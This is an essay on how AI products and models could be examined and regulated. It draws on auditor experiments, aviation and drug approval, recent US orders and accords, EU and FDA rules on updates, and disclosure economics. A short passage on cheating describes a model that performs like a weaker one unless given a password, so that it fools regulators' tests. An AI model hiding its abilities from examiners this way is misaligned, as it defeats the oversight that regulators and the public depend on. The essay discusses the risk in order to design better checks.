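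The best evidence on paid examiners comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required certain plants to have their pollution audited every year, by an auditor that the plant chose and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to the new system, which changed four things:

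- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of negotiating a price with the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Plants in the new system also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

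The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Pollution is also easier to check than many properties of AI, because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney. But the patient chatbot is even easier to check. If an auditor reported 10 missed heart attacks in 2,000 cases when there were really 40, someone who reran 400 of those cases would expect about eight misses, instead of the two implied by the report. The rerun might take an afternoon. A search for ways to misuse a general-purpose model is harder to repeat, because the result depends on the searchers' skill.

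American states have also begun to rely on private examiners. California has two such laws, Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, and Illinois has an audit law, Senate Bill 315. The California measures began in 2025 with different aims. The early draft of SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in court, much as in Scherer's bargain. The early draft of AB 1405 regulated the auditors by requiring them to enrol with a state agency and giving the public a way to report their misconduct.

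The Gujarat auditors were also registered with the state, and they misreported anyway. An audit law should therefore be judged mainly by who picks the auditor and who repeats the auditor's work. If the developer picks the auditor and nobody repeats the work, the law recreates the arrangement under which auditors reported 7% instead of 59%.

### An agency that approves

*Certified Safe*, by Cole Salvador, describes in more detail than most proposals how a public agency could approve AI models, following the steps the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration within the US Department of Energy would examine models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each project would have five stages, and the developer would need the agency's consent to move from one to the next.

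| Stage | What the developer provides | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | An estimate of training computation | Releases small projects from the process |
| Before training | Design, timetable, predicted abilities, safety measures, security of the data centres | Authorises training |
| Training | Test results from intermediate versions, and a plan of final tests | Writes the list of requirements, and can pause training |
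| Showing compliance | Results of the agreed tests, with arguments | Repeats some tests, then allows or refuses release |
| After deployment | Incident reports and notice of changes | Inspects, fines, suspends or revokes |

Before training starts, a board of officials and independent experts decides how closely to supervise the project. The board examines the model's predicted abilities most closely, because they determine how much security the developer needs. A developer that overestimates them pays for protection it doesn't need, but underestimating them risks a pause. For instance, the board could stop the run if the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through training.

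During training, the agency and the developer agree on a certification basis, the list of requirements that the model must meet. Aircraft makers work from a standard list, which requires, for example, that a twin-engine aeroplane can climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet after take-off with one engine failed. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For a model, a special condition might cover an unexpected ability that appeared during training, such as using websites without help.

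In the compliance stage, the developer runs the tests and submits each result when it's ready, so the agency can begin checking before the last test is finished. Officials have full access to the model, including its parameters. They repeat a sample of the tests without telling the developer in advance which ones, and can add their own private tests. If they are satisfied, they issue a deployment card that sets out where and how the developer may release the model. Any other release is illegal. A developer whose model fails one requirement can either change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask permission to sell it in a narrower setting where that requirement doesn't apply.

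Salvador lists 13 difficulties and grades 12 of them. He considers three of them shallow, meaning that known measures can deal with them. Secret training runs are in this group, because they need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Four are too uncertain to grade with confidence, including fraudulent test results and the recruitment of skilled staff. The five he calls deep could defeat the scheme unless researchers make more progress:

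- A firm might release a different model from the one the agency approved, or use an unapproved model secretly inside the company.
- The list of requirements might leave out dangers that nobody has thought of.
- Tests might not show reliably that a model meets a requirement.
- The computation threshold might stop separating dangerous models from safe ones.
- Reviews might slow American developers enough to cost the country its lead.

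The comparison with aircraft is weakest on the second and third of these. A rule that cabin crew must be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated exists because someone foresaw that emergency, and aviation has had a century of accidents to help people foresee others. A list for AI models would have to be written with far less experience, and a model could meet every item and still fail in a way nobody had listed.

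Firms may also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators found out in 2015, when an employee told them against his supervisors' instructions. A developer could do something similar with a model that behaves like a weaker one unless a user enters a password. Repeating the developer's tests wouldn't reveal this. Whistleblower protection would help, and a fingerprint of the model's parameters in the registration statement would reveal whether the developer had switched to another model.

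Salvador supports his scheme by citing aviation's safety record, with only two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out people who died abroad in American-made aircraft. Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after Boeing concealed information about the flight-control software involved, and it had let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. It had also exempted the aircraft from a rule on cockpit alerts. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5bn to settle a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the FAA.

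Carpenter and Ezell see a reason to expect better behaviour from drug companies, which need approval for a stream of new products and can't risk losing the regulator's trust. Salvador thinks the same would hold for AI developers, because their models are out of date within a year or so. Boeing designs a new type of aircraft much less often, which may explain why it risked losing that trust.

### An evaluation programme with no pass mark

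In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put part of this into law. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and parameters on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1m a day. Within about a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

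The programme would have skilled staff and secure buildings, since the department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The bill would give officials the evidence they need to refuse a release, but it sets no standard that a model must meet and gives them no power to refuse. A developer that cooperated fully could therefore release a model with alarming results unless Congress or another agency stepped in. Congress has not passed the bill.

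This may still be a sensible first step. Officials can't set a good pass mark before they have tested a few generations of models, and a bad one would be hard to remove. A developer that never wants a pass mark could make the same argument, so the date for the permanent plan is the most important part of the bill.

### The American security review

President Trump's administration has promised not to license AI models, but since June 2026 it has had more influence over their release than any previous American government. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm McDermott's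 summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also had to design a voluntary framework for developers.

The NSA runs the classified tests, and the government manages a review period before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts the maximum review at 30 days. That is short for a safety review. On the figures used earlier, a 30-day delay to a product worth $100m a year would cost about $8m, compared with $25m for three months. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence, clearance or permit for a new model.

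On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly released version of Mythos 5. A provider that can't quickly tell which users are foreign has little choice but to switch the model off for everyone, and Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic was releasing models in this line again by 1 September, when 9to5Mac reported the launch of Fable 5.1.

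OpenAI then planned a general release of its GPT-5.6 models, but at the government's request it released them on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company objected to making such a process the long-term default, according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk consultancy RANE. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wide release, ending a restriction that had lasted 12 days.

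### Whether it is a licence

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning advocacy group Center for American Progress, makes the strongest claim that this amounts to licensing. It argues that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion. One of its writers called the order an involuntary approval regime when the president signed it, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

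A commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, points out that a president can't create a compulsory licence without a statute, that the order doesn't invoke one, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to enforce it. The export-control measure also has a weak legal basis, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But the worry here was about answers the model might give in future, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone isn't a release. The department could instead have put the model itself on its list of controlled items, but the entry for model parameters belonged to a Biden administration rule that Trump's officials cancelled in May 2025.

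Both sides can be right. The legal commentators are judging whether the government could win in court, while a developer deciding whether to release a model next week has to consider what it would lose before the court ruled. New models overtake old ones within months, so a legally doubtful order that lasts three months can do as much damage as a lawful one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much fear influenced its decision. It may also have wanted good relations with a large customer, or shared some of the government's worries about hacking.

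A real licensing system would at least protect applicants through published criteria, a deadline for the authority, written reasons for a refusal, and an appeal. Developers have little of this. In early August, an official said the White House framework for testing AI models was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* listed which models it covers among the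 open questions.

It is easy to justify keeping the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, but much harder to justify secrecy about which models need a review, how long the review lasts and who decides.

The review also has a skills problem. In comments to Politico quoted by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed, and called the result an "almost vibes-based system". Khan worked for a rival administration, but his claim about staff will be easy to check once the government says who runs the tests. Even skilled testers would be looking for hacking and other threats to national security, so they would have no reason to notice if a triage chatbot built on the model told people having heart attacks to go back to bed.

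Critics disagree about what should replace the review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government needs no power to compel anyone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tests leading models before release by agreement with their developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024. That arrangement has produced skilled testers and little conflict. But it depends on the developer agreeing with the testers when they find something serious.

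### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

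The signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed to deadlines for their commitments when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December 2026. Each also agreed to announce by that date how its controls would stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

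These dates are firmer than anything in the accord's first version, and an auditor inside the company may find problems that a 30-day review would miss. But each company hires its own auditor, and CNA's report mentions no one who will repeat the auditor's work. A board committee can stop a release, but its members owe their duties to the company, and no one outside the company can stop one.

The accord might gain legal force indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that never signed. If a model from a company without an auditor injured someone, the victim's lawyer could ask why the company lacked a safeguard that six competitors had accepted.

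### Capture, fees and queues

Regulators can come to serve the firms they regulate, usually without bribery. Economists call this capture. Officials may depend on a firm's engineers to explain its product, hope for a job there, or hear mostly the firm's side. AI makes dependence on the firm more likely, because few people understand the largest models and developers can pay them far more than a government can. Rules against moving straight from the agency to a developer would help, but they would make recruitment even harder.

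The NSA's security review doesn't depend on the developers' money, but the agency answers to the president. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026, and worries that a president could restrict one company's model and let a rival's through. It cites no proof that this happened with Fable 5. But without published criteria, Anthropic couldn't prove unfair treatment and the government couldn't disprove it. Written reasons and an appeal would protect both.

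Fees raise a similar worry. The FDA spent about $4.6bn on the safety of medical products in its 2024 budget, and slightly more than half came from fees paid by the industry. In return, the agency accepts target dates for its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the analysis. If there is an effect, the cause would be the deadline rather than the fee, because a company pays the same whether the agency approves or refuses its drug. The Gujarat auditors were also paid with money that could ultimately come from the plants, and they became more honest when no single plant controlled it.

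Without deadlines, queues can grow quickly. Suppose an agency can examine 60 products a year and receives 75. After four years it has a backlog of 60, and a new applicant must wait a year before anyone reads its statement. After eight years the wait is two years. The agency can hire more examiners, if it can find them, or examine fewer products. It can also follow the 1938 drug law and let a product go on sale unless the agency objects by a deadline. That would end the wait, but an overloaded agency would then approve its most difficult cases by default, because they take the longest to examine.

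Large firms have an advantage unless firms examine their own statements. The FDA charged a little over $4m in 2024 to review a new drug with clinical data. A fee of that size would be 20% of yearly revenue for a firm that takes in $20m and 0.04% for one that takes in $10bn. The agency waives the fee for a small company's first application, and the AI Act requires notified bodies to consider a provider's size when setting fees. Neither measure covers the cost of the staff who prepare the file, which is usually higher than the fee.

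Knowing the rules can matter even more than having money. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published. A large company that has read the rules can design its next model to pass, which gives it an advantage over newcomers who learn the rules when they fail. Publishing the rules would remove this advantage at almost no cost.

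Salvador considers the burden on small firms a shallow problem, because a firm that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations can afford the paperwork. That is a fair answer for his scheme, but it doesn't help the makers of triage chatbots and hiring software. The amount of paperwork matters to them, which is another reason to let a seller rely on the model maker's registration.

### Different examiners for different products

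| Examiner | Independence | Skill | Speed | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | None | Knows the product best | No queue | Only if managers agree |
| Paid outside body | Weak if the firm chooses and pays it | Good with familiar products | Months, or longer in a backlog | Can withhold a certificate |
| Approving agency | Good, if it resists capture | Must compete with developers for staff | Depends on funding and deadlines | Full |
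| Security review | Independent of firms, not of the president | Strong on hacking at best, no medical role | Up to 30 days | None under the order, but export controls worked like one |

Only the provider needs to examine a spam filter for offices. For the patient chatbot, an outside body is a reasonable choice because the chatbot's advice is easy to check. The regulator should assign the body at random, pay it from a fund to which all providers contribute, and have someone else rerun a fifth of the cases.

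A general-purpose model needs an examiner who can stop its release, because otherwise its provider may be the only organisation able to do so, and a mistake would affect every product built on the model. A security service could run the classified tests and pass the results to a civilian agency, which would decide under published criteria and give its reasons. The agency would need a deadline, and a court could hear the developer's appeal without making the test questions public. The Hawley-Blumenthal programme would give the agency practice until it has learned to set sensible pass marks.

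## When a certified product changes

If an outside body certifies TriageTalk 2.3 and the provider releases version 2.4 a week later, clinics are using a product that nobody outside the company has examined. A drug's formula normally stays the same while it is on sale, so one approval can last for decades, but software firms constantly fix security holes, reword instructions and retrain models.

A certificate could cover a single version, a range of versions that the provider described in advance, or the provider's way of working. Certifying single versions is the strictest option, but a provider that updates weekly would have to file 52 times a year, and urgent fixes would be delayed by review. The FDA tried judging firms' ways of working in a pilot programme and concluded in 2022 that it would need new powers from Congress to go further. American and European law now rely mainly on certifying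 a range of versions described in advance.

### Substantial modification in the EU

Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that under the European Commission's general guide to product law, firms repeat only the tests that the change affects.

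CERRE's example is a hiring tool that a retailer bought to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. The case is less clear if the retailer only retrains the tool each year on recent applications, which may change how demographic groups score relative to one another, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings menu. The answer depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated.

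Providers therefore have a reason to anticipate as many changes as possible. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it can both write and approve a very broad plan for future changes. Changes covered by the plan need no new assessment. The changed system must still meet the Act's requirements, but this protects the public only if someone checks that it does.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows each update to miss 0.1 percentage points more heart attacks than the previous version. Ten updates could take TriageTalk from 0.5% to 1.5% while staying within the plan. McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility and Regulation*, criticised the draft Act for ignoring this gradual risk. They interviewed a regulator's software specialist and three medical device developers, and reported that the profession has no agreed meaning of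 a "substantial" software change. CERRE, whose project had support from companies including Apple and Microsoft, wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, but suggests checking periodically whether they add up to a substantial change. It would be simpler to compare every new version with the one the examiner certified.

A change to one product can also harm another that hasn't changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its scores, even to make them more accurate, the alarms may become less reliable. This can happen without either vendor making a substantial modification.

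### The FDA's change control plan

American device makers normally need a new filing if a software change creates a risk of significant harm, alters a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects clinical performance. Retraining often does at least one of these. In 2019 the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* suggested that the agency could review some changes in advance. The paper distinguished "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change with use. It sorted changes into those that affect performance, inputs or intended use.

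The FDA warned in the paper that it might need new legal powers. Congress provided them in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The current version of the idea is the FDA's nonbinding *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts. The TriageTalk entries below are invented.

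| Part | What the maker describes | TriageTalk's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Each change, specifically enough to test | Retraining every three months on new conversations from the same clinics |
| Method | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release | 2,000 fresh heart-attack cases each time, with no more than 17 missed |
| Impact | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the method controls the risks | May reassure too readily; the test includes patients who suggest their own diagnosis |

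The maker files the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews both together. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can retrain the chatbot every three months without filing again, as long as each new version passes the test. A version that misses 18 heart attacks can't be released under the plan. The maker also has to keep records and tell users about changes as the plan requires. Changes that aren't on the list fall under the ordinary rules.

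The plan must keep the device within its intended use, and a maker can't merely promise to "improve accuracy". The maker normally needs a new filing to widen the plan. Under American law, a rival that uses an updated device as the comparison for its own 510(k) must compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, which limits gradual decline from one product to the next.

A plan also needs a test that reliably catches harmful updates. An update that doubled TriageTalk's miss rate to 1% would still pass the test in the table about 30% of the time. With 8,000 cases and a limit of 55 misses, it would pass less than 1% of the time. The cases have to be fresh, because a firm that reuses them for years will gradually tune its product to them. The FDA hasn't authorised any device based on generative AI, so nobody knows what plan it would accept for a chatbot.

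### Four changes to the patient chatbot

A workable rule is to ask how much of the evidence in the filed statement still applies. If nearly all of it does, the provider files nothing. If part of it does, the provider amends the statement, and if little does, it files a new one.

A provider may change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Adding a line that asks for warmer answers takes a minute and could make the chatbot too reassuring. The effect is easy to measure because each conversation ends in one of three pieces of advice, which a program can count. The provider should rerun the filed tests, log the results, and file nothing if they stay within the limits of its plan. If the results go outside those limits, or the edit weakens a safeguard such as the danger-sign rule, the provider should have to file an amendment.

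A provider that replaces a product's underlying model should file a new statement, because every test result in the old one came from a different model. It can reuse the list of uses and the monitoring plan, and cite the new model's registration. But makers of hosted models retire old versions, sometimes with only a few months' notice, so a chatbot firm waiting ten months for approval could be left with nothing to sell. To prevent this, the law would have to make the model's maker keep the old version running until the examiner decides, or set the examiner a short deadline.

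**A new language.** If the provider adds Spanish, its English results still stand, so it needs only an amendment, which the examiner should approve before release. Translating the old test cases would not be enough, since they may not contain the words Spanish speakers use for chest pain. The danger-sign rule might also look only for English phrases and so fail to protect Spanish speakers.

**A buyer's own fine-tuning.** A clinic that retrains the chatbot on its own records should file a new statement under its own name, since even a little fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. Under the EU AI Act, a buyer that substantially modifies a high-risk system already becomes its provider, and the original provider must supply the necessary information and technical access. But CERRE notes that the Act doesn't appear to make the buyer tell the original provider about the change, so TriageTalk's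 maker could keep counting that clinic's patients in its safety figures.

Few clinics could afford to file, so most would give up on fine-tuning. That would be a loss if local training would have helped their patients. The provider could instead offer fine-tuning as a feature, with limits and automatic tests that the examiner has already approved, so that the clinic would not need to file.

### Monitoring, incidents and suspension

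In TriageTalk's statement, the provider promises to suspend the chatbot after more than three missed heart attacks in a month. At the expected rate of 15 a year, chance alone would cause a suspension in about 37% of years. If a bad update tripled that rate, the provider would notice after about two months on average. Raising the limit to more than five would reduce false alarms to about 2% of years, but the provider would then take nearly six months to notice the tripling. Counting less serious errors, such as bad advice that a nurse corrected in time, would give the provider more data and an earlier warning.

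The plan would also miss patients who died at home, because clinics report only those who went into hospital within 48 hours of being advised to stay at home. An examiner should require the provider to check death records too.

In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system or medical device must report a death within ten days of learning that its product may have caused it. A provider that believes its system breaks the AI Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and national authorities can order this if the provider doesn't act. In American device law, a software fix can count as a "recall" even if nothing is removed from a hospital.

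### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

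These figures suggest that better testing before sale would prevent some recalls, but they don't prove it. The researchers relied on what makers had published, so they could not count faults that a maker fixed quietly in an update. Publicly traded companies had almost six times the odds of a recall. The researchers suspect that pressure from investors is the reason, but large companies may also have more customers to notice faults.

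A later study weakens the evidence linking recalls to testing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or August 2024. FDA records showed that 43 were recalled, half of them within 458 days. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high, so there may be no difference. Devices flagged by a tool that tracks safety reports were about four times as likely to be recalled at any given time, but this estimate is also very uncertain, and reports of a fault tend to come before its recall.

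### Released weights

A provider that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also try an update on 1% of users and switch back if something goes wrong. It can do neither with copies of the weights that people have downloaded. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those already on people's computers.

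People can keep using the old version of a model after its maker releases a corrected one. The maker also doesn't know who has a copy, so it can't warn them all and may never hear about incidents. A regulator can still reach firms that sell products built on the model. If a triage company files a statement naming the model, the authority can order it to switch. Withdrawal works fairly well against careless medical advice, which comes from identifiable sellers, but hardly at all against criminals.

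A clinic that downloads a model can check its fingerprint to confirm that it is the one the examiner tested, whereas a hosted model might change at any time. But the maker can't undo a bad release of a downloadable model, so the examiner has to be more cautious. The examiner should test the model with its safeguards removed and after hostile fine-tuning, since both will happen. It could also require a few months of hosted use before allowing downloads, which would reveal some faults while the maker can still fix them.

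### Is monitoring more important?

Some critics would move much of the regulator's effort to the period after sale. Coleman and Pencina (*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Paragon Health Institute, 2025) call checks before sale "still necessary" but not sufficient for AI, because some faults appear only after months of use. They would concentrate on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could hurt patients. Some devices would undergo their original tests again at lengthening intervals. For others, hospitals' record systems would collect errors and near misses, and hospitals using the same device would compare results through a shared registry. They want the scheme to be voluntary and expect makers to join for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation.

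The statistical case for monitoring is strong because a year of real use would include more heart-attack patients than TriageTalk's whole test. The FDA has limited powers and staff for this work. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after sale.

But monitoring finds a fault only after it has reached patients. It works when harm is visible, quick and easy to trace, as with a missed heart attack, but not when hiring software ranks some applicants slightly too low. A voluntary scheme is also likely to attract careful firms first. A hospital can't tell that a product has got worse unless someone measured how good it was at the start.

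Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a clearance lapses unless the maker supplies confirming data. For the patient chatbot, the examiner could accept a smaller test before sale, limit the first year to a few clinics, and let the certificate expire if the hospital and death records don't support the estimate. A general-purpose model with downloadable weights would need nearly all its checking before sale, because its copies would keep working after the certificate expired.

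## The case for publishing the statements

An examiner could let TriageTalk's certificate lapse without explaining why or releasing the registration statement, the test reports and the hospital records, and the decision would still bind the provider. Publishing these documents therefore needs its own justification. Supporters usually make four claims: buyers will choose safer products, outsiders will catch what the examiner missed, firms will take more care when people are watching, and people will gradually learn enough to judge the regulator as well as the firms.

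These claims depend on different readers. Publication improves buyers' choices only if many buyers read and understand what a firm publishes, but a single cardiologist could spot a badly designed test. Evidence for one claim therefore gives little support to the others.

### Whether firms would publish anyway

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that firms may reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it. Suppose five triage chatbots miss 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 1% of heart attacks, and each provider knows its own figure. If nobody publishes, clinics assume that every chatbot misses the average, 0.6%. The two best providers therefore gain by publishing. Clinics then assume that the other three chatbots average 0.8%, so the provider with 0.6% publishes too. The remaining two average 0.9%, so the provider with 0.8% also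 gains by publishing. The worst provider can stay silent, but clinics can now infer that its chatbot misses 1%. Economists call this unravelling.

If firms would disclose voluntarily, a law that forces them to publish changes nothing. But according to Jin and Leslie's 2003 study of restaurants, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, that result holds only if buyers can verify the information at no cost. A clinic can't, because it would need thousands of test cases and a doctor to grade the answers, so a provider with a 1% error rate could claim 0.2%. Clinics would learn to ignore such claims, and an honest provider would gain nothing from honesty. Having a regulator check the claims would solve this, though Guha and colleagues warn that the agency would need technical staff.

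Unravelling also fails if buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has test results to withhold. Suppose five more providers sell chatbots with the same spread of miss rates but never tested them. Clinics can't tell these providers from those that tested and kept quiet. The tested providers with miss rates of 0.8% and 1% now benefit from staying silent, because clinics will assume that a silent provider's chatbot misses about 0.69%. A provider that suspects its chatbot has a high miss rate then also has a reason not to test it.

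Buyers also need to understand the figures. A rival that tested its chatbot mostly on colds and sprains could advertise "99.5% accuracy", which sounds the same as TriageTalk's result on heart attacks but is almost no evidence of safety.

Even when official inspectors do the checking, a business's silence about its results can be ambiguous. Maricopa County in Arizona grades restaurants on hygiene and lets them choose whether to post their grades. *Incomplete Disclosure* reports that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and that among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to post it. The paper favors the explanation that the best restaurants thought they had no need to prove themselves, while those with weaker As and stronger Bs posted their grades to stand out. Diners who avoided every restaurant without a posted grade would have missed some of the cleanest kitchens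 in the county.

AI developers haven't all chosen to disclose voluntarily either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a developer one point for each of 100 items of information it publishes, such as the sources of its training data. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from an average of 58 in 2024. They disclosed least about training data, training computation, and what happened once people were using their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

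The fall in scores overstates any decline in disclosure, because the compilers added new items and scored some companies for the first time. The gap between the scores of 95 and 14 is harder to dismiss. If customers took a lack of disclosure as a sign of a bad product, xAI would have had a strong reason to disclose more. The compilers suspect that the large developers in the middle of the ranking disclose enough to avoid embarrassment and see no reward for doing more. The index also counts disclosures without judging safety, so a developer could earn a high score by candidly describing a dangerous model.

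### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence that buyers use published information comes from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection result on a card in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had already been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could see the results.

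Jin and Leslie obtained records of every inspection from 1996 to 1998, quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants from sales tax records, and hospital admissions across California. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, so they could compare restaurants with and without compulsory cards. They estimated that the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its score, but afterwards a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than one with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

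The hospital figure mattered most, because inspectors might have raised grades by marking more generously once a bad grade could ruin a business. Fewer sick people would suggest that the kitchens really were cleaner. According to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grades since the original study appeared. Officials or commentators cited the hospital figure in 61% of the debates they found.

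Ho and his co-authors wanted to run their own trial of grading around Seattle, but hospital admissions there varied too much for a trial to detect even a 20% fall. They re-examined the Los Angeles data to find out why the effect there had been so clear. They reproduced the original result, which used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. But when they extended the data to 1983–2009 and added laboratory reports of illness, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state just before the original data began. Its main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single ranch.

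Salmonella cases then fell across Southern California, including in neighbouring Orange County, which never graded its restaurants.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (cards from 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no cards) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. They found an effect of almost exactly the same size, so the method was measuring something other than the effect of the cards, probably the end of the outbreak.

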